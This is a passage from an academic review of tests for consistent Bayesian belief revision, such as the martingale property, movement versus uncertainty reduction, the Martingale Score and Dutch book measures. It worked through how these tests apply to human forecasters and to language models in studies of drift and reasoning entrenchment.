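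De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental writing, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the most probable option. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have been abandoned has evidence that the true one has not been formulated yet. Named hypotheses can be just as obscure, for example to someone who has heard of two theories in physics but understands neither. These examples show that we can reason about some catch-alls, but they don't help the doctor with her blood test. From a record of fevers that turned out to have unfamiliar causes, she may be able to estimate how probable the catch-all should be, but not how often those causes will produce a positive result next time.

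Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "everything else" is well defined for someone who has no access to the full range of possibilities. They allow that an agent may have a credence in a catch-all, but deny that rationality clearly demands it. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020), de Canson offers a reason to demand it, namely that nobody should be certain about what she has not observed. Even if that is right, a catch-all makes room for a new possibility without guaranteeing that the other credences should stay the same. The filmgoer's change of mind was a refinement, and it still altered her credence in a thriller.

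### What is left of reflection

The doctor cannot form an expectation about her later credence in a disease she cannot describe. But she can already state the claim "the cause is a virus" and estimate what her credence in it will be after tomorrow's medical journal arrives. Reflection and the martingale property apply to that estimate.

She can also use them to decide how large her catch-all should be. Suppose her credence is 0.60 in the virus, 0.40 in the bacterium and 0 in the catch-all. She thinks there is an even chance that the journal will describe another possible cause, in which case her first two credences will fall to 0.48 and 0.32. Otherwise they will stay the same. The expected value of her later credence in the virus is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is less than 0.60. If she were certain that the journal would describe another cause, a bettor could profit from the foreseen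 fall in her credence without either of them knowing what the disease was.

If she regards the coming change as reasonable, she should change her credences now to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 for a catch-all. The size of the catch-all follows from how likely she thinks a discovery is and how much credence she would then give it. Past discoveries are some guide to both. Karni and Vierø (2016) study decision makers like her, who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine.

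Pettigrew is less hopeful. Two of the arguments he examines, one from bets and one from accuracy, support only the averaging condition, applied to the old propositions. He shows that this condition excludes little. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left. If you learn to tell socialists from communists, you will lower it to 5/12, and if you learn to tell social conservatives from fiscal ones, you will raise it to 7/12. Neither response makes much sense, but the condition allows them because they average to 1/2. If you see only one change, you can usually invent another that would have balanced it.

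Full reflection is more demanding. If you think that the distinction you happen to learn has nothing to do with Jan's politics, your present credence that she is on the left, conditional on your later credence being 5/12, is still 1/2. Reflection requires it to be 5/12, so your dispositions conflict with your present opinions. You can notice this conflict without the concept of a socialist, because the condition mentions only Jan's being on the left and a number. But you can notice it only if you expect that your credence might move to 5/12, and someone who has never thought about where a new distinction might lead her has no such expectation.

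## How can an observer test for consistent revision?

Reflection and the martingale property concern what the doctor expects her later credence to be, and an observer usually cannot see that expectation. He can record her credences before and after many cases and calculate the average change. But that average weights each result by how often it occurs rather than by how probable she thought it was. If her probabilities don't match the frequencies, she can satisfy the martingale property and still show a nonzero average change.

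### A faithful conditioner who fails

Suppose 70 per cent of patients with a certain rash have an infection. A test for the infection is correct 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. Three doctors know how reliable the test is and condition on its result exactly, but they start with different credences that a patient is infected.

| Credence before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average the doctor expects | Average over real patients |
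|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The first doctor is overconfident. She expects a positive result with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, but only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of her patients test positive, so her credence falls from 0.9 to 0.87 on average. The third doctor is underconfident, and her credence rises to 0.64 on average. All three doctors respond perfectly to the evidence, but only the second would pass a test that requires an average change of zero.

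In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) take as their standard case an agent who updates by Bayes' theorem and, as an extra assumption, starts from a prior that matches the real probability. They note that if an agent updates correctly from any other prior, its beliefs will drift, on average, towards the right one. An observer who finds such a drift learns that either the agent's updating or its prior is wrong.

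The observer could avoid the assumption by asking for the missing expectations. Suppose the first doctor says before the test that a positive result has a probability of 0.74, and that her credence in infection will be 0.97 after a positive result and 0.69 after a negative one. These answers fit her present credence of 0.90, however many patients are infected. If the result is positive, the observer can check whether her credence rises to 0.97. But this works only for evidence that he can list in advance. For a black-box update, he would have to ask the system to predict its later credence directly, and a language model could pass that test by repeating its current answer.

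### What credences alone can refute

An observer who assumes nothing about the agent's expectations can refute very little. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines an analyst who studies a large group of identical agents. The analyst knows the credences they all start with and exactly how many end with each later set of credences, but not how probable they thought each piece of evidence was. With finitely many possibilities, the analyst can rule out conditioning only if some agents end up giving credence to a possibility they all initially excluded. Diaconis and Zabell's result already implied this for a single change, and Molavi's result shows that observing the whole range of changes doesn't let the analyst refute any more.

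In one of Molavi's examples, every agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in some claim. A quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain of it. Nobody's credence falls, and the average rises to 0.95. Yet they could all have conditioned correctly if they had begun with the following credences.

| | Evidence that leads to 0.8 | Evidence that leads to 1 | Evidence that never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
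| Claim true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claim false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Conditioning on the first kind of evidence gives 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8, and conditioning on the second gives 1. The agents also thought there was a 44 per cent chance of seeing evidence that would refute the claim, which kept their starting credence down to 0.5. They responded correctly to the evidence even though they were wrong about how it would turn out.

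Stronger tests need stronger assumptions about what the agents expected. If the analyst assumes that they expected only the kinds of evidence that really occur, though perhaps in the wrong proportions, their starting credence must be a weighted average of the later ones. Skyrms and Huttegger discuss this averaging condition. The agents in the example fail it, because 0.5 does not lie between 0.8 and 1. If the analyst also assumes that they had the proportions right, their starting credence must equal the observed average of the later ones. Molavi proves that the martingale property, applied to observed averages, is the complete test of conditioning only under this last assumption.

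The result is slightly less permissive when there are infinitely many possibilities. According to *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), the later credences then cannot have heavier tails than the starting ones. If an agent starts out treating extreme values of some quantity as vanishingly improbable, there is a limit to how much more probable conditioning can make them on average.

Each of Molavi's agents updates only once. If an agent saw a thousand similar cases and still expected 44 per cent of them to produce a refutation, we could fairly ask why it had not learned from its record. This objection is weaker for a language model that sees each case in a separate conversation, because with fixed weights it keeps no record of the others. To rule out the missing record as an explanation, an experimenter would have to describe the past frequencies in the prompt or ask the model what evidence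 it expects.

### Comparing movement with lost uncertainty

Someone whose opinion swings back and forth without becoming more settled seems to be overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin build a test on this idea. They define the movement of a series of credences as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty at credence p as p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. If the martingale property holds, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

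Let p be the present credence and p′ the next one. Then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The left side is the movement in one step minus the fall in uncertainty. At the time of the first credence, p is known, and the expected value of p′ is p under the martingale property. The right side therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever the evidence is. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a series of any length.

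Suppose a credence of 0.5 will move to 0.2 or 0.8. In either case, the movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. In a single series, the movement and the fall in uncertainty need not be equal. On the path 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, the movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but uncertainty has not fallen. This doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, because an agent at 0.9 should sometimes return to 0.5. If the only alternative is to reach 1, the return has probability 0.2 under the martingale property.

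| Path | Probability once at 0.9 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If agents at 0.9 return to 0.5 more often than one time in five, average movement will exceed the average fall in uncertainty.

A single series with a lot of movement can be strong evidence of inconsistent revision. If a consistent agent starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, its expected movement is 0.25. Because movement is never negative, it can reach 5 at most 5 per cent of the time without pushing the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to 2.69 by also limiting how widely movement can vary. A forecaster who goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then swings four times between 0.9 and 0.1 passes it, with a movement of 0.16 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.72. There is no matching threshold for too little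 movement. For example, if a candidate would lose an election by making one blunder but gets through a long campaign without any, an observer's confidence in him should rise in tiny steps.

With a collection of series, an observer can test whether the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this test only when total movement is at least 3, because the usual statistical approximation can fail when every change is small. They also report the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, where 1.20 means that movement was 20 per cent greater.

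### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data.

| Source of the probabilities | Number of events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball website that estimates each team's chance of winning during a game | 11,753 | 0.931 |
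| Betfair, a British betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.046 |

The volunteers' credences moved too much, and about 64 per cent of individuals showed excess movement. People with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second half too. The correlation between the two halves was 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, so the test seems to detect a lasting habit. The betting market came much closer to balance, and its ratio fell to 1.012 when the researchers removed very small trades.

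FanGraphs' algorithm apparently looks up how often teams in similar situations went on to win. This sensible method can give probabilities that are accurate at each moment but inconsistent over time. Suppose teams leading 2–0 always win and teams leading 2–1 usually win. An algorithm that uses only the current score could move from 100 per cent to 75 per cent because it ignores the earlier 2–0 lead. It would still pass a calibration test, which checks whether events given a probability of 75 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time.

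The sign of the difference gives some clue to the kind of mistake. The one-step difference, (2p − 1)(p − p′), is positive when credences tend to move back towards 0.5. Suppose someone with a correct credence of 0.2 receives a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Conditioning would take her to 0.50 or 0.06. If she counts the signal twice, she moves to 0.80 or 0.02 instead. On average, her movement is then 0.138, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.098. Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting earlier evidence also produces excess movement in this setting, and that underreaction produces too little.

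However, overconfident starting credences can look like overreaction. The first doctor in the table conditions perfectly, but her average movement over real patients is 0.020 while her uncertainty *rises* by 0.007. The volunteers' ratio of 1.20 might therefore reflect bad starting credences as well as bad updating. Not every bad prior has this effect. In one simulation, agents began at 0.6 when 0.5 was correct, then updated correctly through a long series of signals. With 100 series, the movement test rejected them 6 per cent of the time, close to its intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A simple test of the average change rejected them 52 per cent of the time.

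The test cannot detect a mistake in a first step from exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero. If every agent moved from 0.5 to 0.75, their credences would violate the martingale property, but movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.0625. An agent that ignores evidence can also pass, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. Overreaction early in a series can also offset underreaction later.

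Measurement error pushes the result upwards. If a credence never changes but each reading has an independent error with variance σ², the readings will move by an average of 2σ² per step, with no average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that this could explain the volunteers' results only if readings had a standard deviation of about 0.13 around a credence of 0.5, which they consider implausibly large. A language model whose stated probability varies between runs could come closer to that, so an experimenter should measure this variation before interpreting any excess movement.

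### Predicting the change from the first credence

A simpler test uses only two readings for each question. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to the relation between the first credence and the change that follows:

change = intercept + slope × first credence + error.

He et al. call the slope the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further relative to low ones. They call this belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of existing beliefs. A negative slope means that credences tend to move back towards the middle.

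This test is closely related to the previous one and shares some of its weaknesses. When the average change is zero, excess movement per step equals −2 × slope × the variance of the first credences. An entrenched agent therefore moves too little for the uncertainty it loses.

The slope cannot detect a constant shift. If credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, every credence has risen by 0.1, but the slope is zero. The intercept is 0.1, so an experimenter who reports both will detect the shift. Some curved patterns leave both at zero. If 0.2 becomes 0.3, 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 0.8 becomes 0.9, the changes are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Their average and the slope are both zero, although anyone who knew the pattern could predict every change. Sorting the first credences into bands and averaging the change in each band would reveal the pattern.

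Noise in the first reading lowers the slope. Suppose a model's credence is 0.4 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, and these credences never change. The second reading is exact, but the first is 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability.

| Actual credence at both times | First reading | Second reading | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
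| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The average recorded change is +0.1 when the first reading is 0.3, zero when it is 0.5 and −0.1 when it is 0.7. The slope is −0.5, so the model's beliefs seem to move strongly back toward 0.5, although they do not. Smaller errors can hide real entrenchment. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in the first readings, a true slope of 0.1 will be measured as about −0.01.

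This matters for the Martingale Score because He and colleagues take their readings from a judge model, which rates each stage of the reasoning. Their main judge's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters. An error that affects both readings equally, such as always rating the model 0.1 too high, cancels when the experimenter subtracts one reading from the other, but independent errors do not. One remedy is to take two separate first readings, then use one to calculate the change and the other to predict it. In the example above, the slope would then be zero.

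Poorly fitting starting credences can raise or lower the slope. Suppose the three doctors also see patients with a second rash, of whom only 30 per cent are infected, and their starting credences for these patients are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. This group is the mirror image of the first. The overconfident doctor's credence falls by about 0.03 from 0.90 and rises by the same amount from 0.10, giving a slope of about −0.08. The underconfident doctor has a slope of 0.35 and looks badly entrenched, even though she conditions perfectly and only started too close to the middle. A language model that hedges in its first sentences would produce the same pattern.

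He and colleagues justify the score by citing Molavi for the claim that the martingale property "has been shown to be the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". But Molavi's theorem supports this claim for observed averages only if the agent has correct beliefs about how its evidence will turn out. A non-zero slope shows that an observer could predict how the credences would change. It does not show that the agent could have predicted the change, or that the agent responded wrongly to anything it learned.

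A slope of zero does not prove that a model reasons well. A model that answers 0.6 both before and after reading a decisive laboratory report also has a slope of zero, which is a perfect score. To catch this failure, experimenters need cases where they know roughly how much the evidence should change the credence.

### Measuring the size of a Dutch book

Unlike the tests so far, a Dutch book test uses the logical relations between claims. It looks for a set of bets that would profit the bettor whatever happens, so it needs no assumption about real frequencies. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes measuring a language model's incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against its stated probabilities.

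Let p_i be the probability that the model states for event i, and b_i the bettor's stake on it. A negative stake means that he sells a ticket. If 1_i(w) is 1 when event i happens in possible outcome w and 0 when it does not, his profit in that outcome is

profit(w) = Σ b_i × (1_i(w) − p_i).

The measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee by betting at the system's stated probabilities, with total stakes Σ|b_i| of at most 1. Without this limit, the bettor could multiply any guaranteed profit indefinitely. Finding the maximum is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. By de Finetti's theorem, the maximum is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent, so if it is zero, no other test of the same probabilities could show them to be incoherent.

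In the earlier example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation. The bettor sells her half a ticket on each for 0.375 + 0.15 = 0.525. He pays out 0.5 whether or not A is true, so his guaranteed profit is 0.025 per unit staked. This profit equals the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones. She could make her credences coherent by moving them to 0.725 and 0.275, and any other correction would also change at least one of them by at least 0.025. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that the two quantities are always equal and traces the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

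This test is hard to compute for the same reason as the algorithm for a logical inductor. The number of possible outcomes doubles with each unrelated yes-or-no claim, and the program needs a separate condition for each outcome. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is computationally hard in general, but an observer can limit the bettor to books on two or three related claims. A bettor limited in this way may miss a conflict that appears only when he combines more claims.

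### Stock forecasts from fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the measure to forecasts of share prices. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each pair, they gave the models the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Each range combined one or more of four bins, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation either side of it. This gives 14 possible events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

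In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a share price falling by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to it rising by up to one, and 0.8167 to the return landing in either range. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the share price does.

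The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, while the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every share would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent.

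Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the profit. Some prompt changes that might seem helpful also raised it. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it substantially. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how many past returns fell in each bin lowered the profit, but telling it to count the returns itself and start from the resulting proportions raised it. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

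Some of this incoherence may come from random variation between sessions rather than a stable conflict in the model's beliefs. The measure can never be negative, so random variation pushes it up. If a model's answers about A and its negation averaged 0.7 and 0.3 but varied independently, most pairs would not add up to exactly 1. In their main results, Andrews and Sarkar calculate the profit for each set of answers and then average the profits, which does not remove this effect. They also tested averaging repeated answers before calculating the profit, which reduces the random part.

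### Adding a bet at a later time

Andrews's proposal and the stock experiment both test whether answers are coherent at a single time, so they would miss a bad revision from one coherent set of answers to another. To detect such a revision, the bettor needs to make a trade after it.

On Monday, the second patient's doctor has a credence of 0.5 in a positive test and 0.4 in a positive test together with infection, but after a positive test her credence in infection would be only 0.6. The program now has three prices and three possible outcomes, and the last trade takes place only if the test is positive. This is its solution, scaled up so that the main ticket pays $1:

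| Bettor's trade | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: sells for $0.40 a ticket that pays $1 if the test is positive and the patient is infected | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Monday: buys for $0.30 a ticket that pays $0.60 if the test is positive | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Tuesday, after a positive test: buys for $0.60 a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is infected | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | No trade |
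| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The stakes add up to 1 + 0.60 + 1 = 2.60, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.10 / 2.60, or about 0.038. If she updated her probability to 0.8 after a positive test, as conditioning requires, the guaranteed profit would be zero.

An experimenter could run the same experiment on a language model. In one session he would ask for the two Monday probabilities, and in another he would give the model the positive result and ask about infection. In the first prompt, he should tell the model that it will learn only whether the test was positive or negative, so that the possible evidence forms a partition. He should also repeat the Monday questions without adding evidence. If the repeated answers already allow a profit of 0.03, a profit of 0.038 after the test result is only weak evidence of inconsistent revision.

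The bettor must fix his trades for each possible result before he sees the model's later answer. Otherwise he could profit from any change in the answer, however reasonable. Dragonevskiy lets a bettor who knows both answers trade on the difference between them only when the two contexts are meant to be equivalent, such as two wordings of the same question. This is fair because rewording a question should not change the answer, while new evidence or further reasoning sometimes should.

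For a black-box update, the experimenter could replace the test result with a range for the later credence. He would ask the model how probable it is that its later credence will lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and how probable it is both that this will happen and that the patient is infected. The second answer divided by the first should also lie between 0.7 and 0.8. This tests reflection without assuming that the model's expectations fit the world, but the model must have expectations about its later answers that stay reasonably stable when he asks in different ways. He could instead run the model many times and check whether its present credence lies within the range of its later credences, though a limited number of runs might miss a rare high or low credence.

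### Assumptions and blind spots

The tests are most useful together because they rely on different assumptions, though all the tests in the table depend on the numbers reflecting what the agent believes.

| Test | Further assumptions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credence never rises from zero | None about the agent's expectations | Almost every kind of bad revision |
| The average change is zero | The agent's expectations match real frequencies | Errors that cancel across cases |
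| The first credence does not predict the change | The same, with little noise in the first reading | Constant shifts, some curved patterns, and failure to update at all |
| Movement equals the fall in uncertainty | The same, with little noise in any reading | Mistakes in a step from exactly 0.5, errors that cancel, and ignored evidence |
| No Dutch book at one time | The claims' logical relations are known, and answers vary little between sessions | Every fault in revision, and coherent but inaccurate beliefs |
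| No Dutch book with a later trade | The same, with either a known list of possible evidence or stated expectations about later credences | Coherent but inaccurate beliefs, and changes about which the agent has no expectations |

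## Do language models revise their beliefs consistently?

Suppose a drug company is testing a headache treatment on 100 patients and has results for 50 of them. It could ask a language model to predict the next result immediately, or first have the model make up results for several more patients, one after another, and then ask for a prediction. The made-up results add no information about the drug, so the average prediction over many repetitions of the second method should equal the immediate prediction.

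Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use a trial like this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to introduce a form of the martingale property for data whose order does not matter. If Z₁, ..., Zₙ are the results so far, it requires, for every k,

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z given Z₁, ..., Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z given Z₁, ..., Zₙ).

The model's probability that the next patient will recover should equal its probability that the tenth patient from now will.

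### When the model supplies its own data

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on three kinds of artificial data: coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short text records of whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. They had each model continue the data many times, measured how far the results drifted along the continuations, and compared this with the drift a standard Bayesian model would produce by chance.

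In the coin experiment, after seeing 50 flips, most models stayed within the expected range over the next 25, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent over the next 100. In the main bell-curve experiment, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with the patient records. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian.

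Long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short.

Their requirement also differs from the martingale property for a single claim, because it compares the model's probabilities for two different events. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip. If it writes "heads", it gives heads 0.8 on the flip after that, and if it writes "tails", 0.4.

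| Next two flips | Probability |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.40 |
| Heads, tails | 0.10 |
| Tails, heads | 0.20 |
| Tails, tails | 0.30 |

The model fails the test because it gives heads a probability of 0.50 on the first flip and 0.60 on the second. Yet no Dutch book exists against these numbers. The model's present credence of 0.60 that the second flip will be heads equals the average of the credences it might have after the first flip, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4. This holds for any model that samples one token at a time from its own probabilities, because its probability for a later token is that average.

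The model mistakenly treats "tails, heads" as twice as probable as "heads, tails", although the order should make no difference. The usual Bayesian treatment of a coin rules out mistakes of this kind, and Falck and colleagues' results are good evidence that the models made them. The results are not evidence that a model's credence in any one claim moves in a direction the model could foresee.

### A hundred answers to one question

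Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. Their prompt tells a model to write 100 answers to one question, each drawn at random from its own probabilities for the options. After each answer, they read the model's probabilities for the next one from the network, so they need neither a judge nor a stated probability. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on three sets of questions.

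On a common-sense question given to Llama, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this shift to the early part of a simulation, which statisticians discard because the simulation has not yet reached its stable state. They warn that a stable average does not prove that the martingale property holds. Suppose half the runs give option A a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.2, and each run then switches to the other value. The average stays at 0.5, but anyone who knew a run's current probability could predict its next change.

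The researchers found two ways to reduce the early drift. In the first, they asked the model the question in separate sessions, collected one or five answers, and put these "seed answers" at the start of the list. They suggest that the seeds help by giving the model a rough record of how divided its answers are, which it would otherwise have to build up as it goes along.

The second way is to fine-tune the model. For an earlier and a later position in the list, Kim and colleagues average the model's probabilities over many runs and minimize

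loss = −Σ p_later(a) × log p_earlier(a),

summed over the answer options a. They hold the later probabilities fixed while adjusting the network, so training pulls the early answers towards the later ones. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. They prove that if the remaining gap between every pair of positions is at most ε, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the violation of the martingale property is at most proportional to √ε. In practice, they train on pairs of positions only a few steps apart, so the theorem does not fully cover the trained models. Drift nevertheless fell sharply for both models on all three sets of questions, and seed answers reduced it further.

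The settled probabilities may not be what the model really believes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot reach immediately, but their results for Llama raise some doubt about this. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| How Llama answers | Common-sense accuracy | Calibration error | General-knowledge accuracy | Calibration error |
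|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, once | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| In a list, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| In a list, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| After fine-tuning, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Without seeds, long lists give far worse answers than a direct question. The probabilities in these lists have stabilized, but they differ from those behind the model's ordinary answers. Less drift doesn't always improve calibration either. Five seeds made Llama's calibration worse on the common-sense questions and better on the general-knowledge ones. Kim and colleagues accept that consistency alone doesn't guarantee calibration, and that their training stabilizes a model's probabilities whether or not they are right.

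A model can also pass the test simply by following instructions. The prompt for Llama tells the model to ignore its earlier answers. A model that obeyed perfectly would give the same probabilities at every position, whatever they were, and would show no drift. Some of the early drift may therefore reflect how well the model follows an unusual instruction.

### Getting surer while reasoning

A different kind of change occurs when a model reasons its way to an answer. He and colleagues measured this with their Martingale Score, the slope that relates a credence to the change that follows it. They used questions from three domains:

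- forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against them
- submissions to a machine learning conference, which the model had to accept or reject after reading the abstract and the reviewers' arguments.

The study covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought) or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, told to question its opinion, or told to argue only for the opinion it already held. In total, there were 54 chain-of-thought set-ups and 54 debates. GPT-4o also served as the judge, supplying a credence for each step.

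The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought set-ups. The table shows how many of the 18 scores in each domain were positive and, in brackets, how many of those were statistically significant.

| Domain | Positive, chain of thought | Average score, chain of thought | Positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 (15) | 0.04 | 6 (0) |
| Contested opinions | 18 (18) | 0.10 | 17 (4) |
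| Paper review | 15 (15) | 0.06 | 18 (11) |

The averages are of signed scores. For paper review, He and colleagues give a higher figure, 0.086, which matches the average of the scores' absolute values.

These scores are for a single step of reasoning, and the shifts they measure can build up over many steps. If each step increased a credence's distance from 0.5 by 10%, ten steps would move a credence of 0.60 to about 0.76. At the average rate for forecasting, ten steps would move it to about 0.65.

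Entrenchment was weaker overall with debate, and He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces it. In forecasting, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero, and most were negative. In paper review, however, debate scored higher than chain of thought in 13 of the 18 comparisons, so the benefit may depend on the domain. DeepSeek R1 showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models. Its developers trained it specifically to reason at length, as is the case for many current models, so the scores of the other five may be a poor guide to today's systems.

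### Entrenchment or a hesitant start?

He et al. interpret a positive score as entrenchment, but a model that starts out too cautious and then updates correctly would also score positive. Real outcomes can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model initially gives some events a credence of 0.7 and others 0.3, and they happen 80 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. Its initial credences are too close to 0.5, so good reasoning should make them more extreme. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome, so lower is better.

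| Credences after reasoning | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.170 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.183 |

The ideal slope for this model is 0.50, so a slope of zero is a fault, and only the part above 0.50 is entrenchment. The Martingale Score does not correct for the justified slope, but an experimenter can estimate that slope by checking how often events happen at each level of initial credence, and then subtract it from the measured slope.

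The forecasting results still count against the idea that the models merely started out cautious. If the models had been gaining only justified confidence, their forecasts should have improved, but set-ups with larger scores tended to have worse final Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always forecasting 0.5, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. He and colleagues found that the association remained when they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. It is still a correlation, so something they did not measure, such as how difficult the questions are for a given model, could affect both scores.

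The case for entrenchment is weaker outside forecasting. The contested opinions have no agreed answers to check against. For paper review, He and colleagues say they did not show a link with accuracy, and they suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to reveal one. The reviews are also in the prompt from the start, so a model that grows more confident may just be working out what they imply.

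Instructions to argue for one side increased entrenchment in forecasting, as expected, but had no clear effect on the average over all domains. The average scores were 0.082 with these instructions, 0.075 with none and 0.072 with instructions to be critical, and the margins of error overlap. The only three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper review under the one-sided instructions. One possible reason is that a model that takes a strong position in its first sentence has little room left to become more extreme. If so, a low score would not be evidence of open-mindedness.

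Later steps may bias the judge's ratings of earlier ones. The judging prompt in the paper contains the whole chain of reasoning, and the judge has to fill in a credence for every step as if it had not read the later ones. Suppose a model's opening expresses no view, so the judge should rate it 0.5. A judge that has seen the ending might instead rate the opening 0.6 if the final credence is 0.9, and 0.4 if it is 0.1. High first ratings would then come before rises and low ones before falls, which gives a positive slope without any entrenchment. Judges that share this bias would still agree with each other. Showing the judge only the text up to each step would remove the problem.

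The models tested probably show some entrenchment in forecasting. In the other two domains, a cautious start or a judge influenced by the ending could account for much of the result.

### Too little movement or too much?

An experimenter can give a model new evidence and compare its revised belief with the one Bayes' theorem prescribes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* with models from five families that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The largest had about 15 billion parameters.

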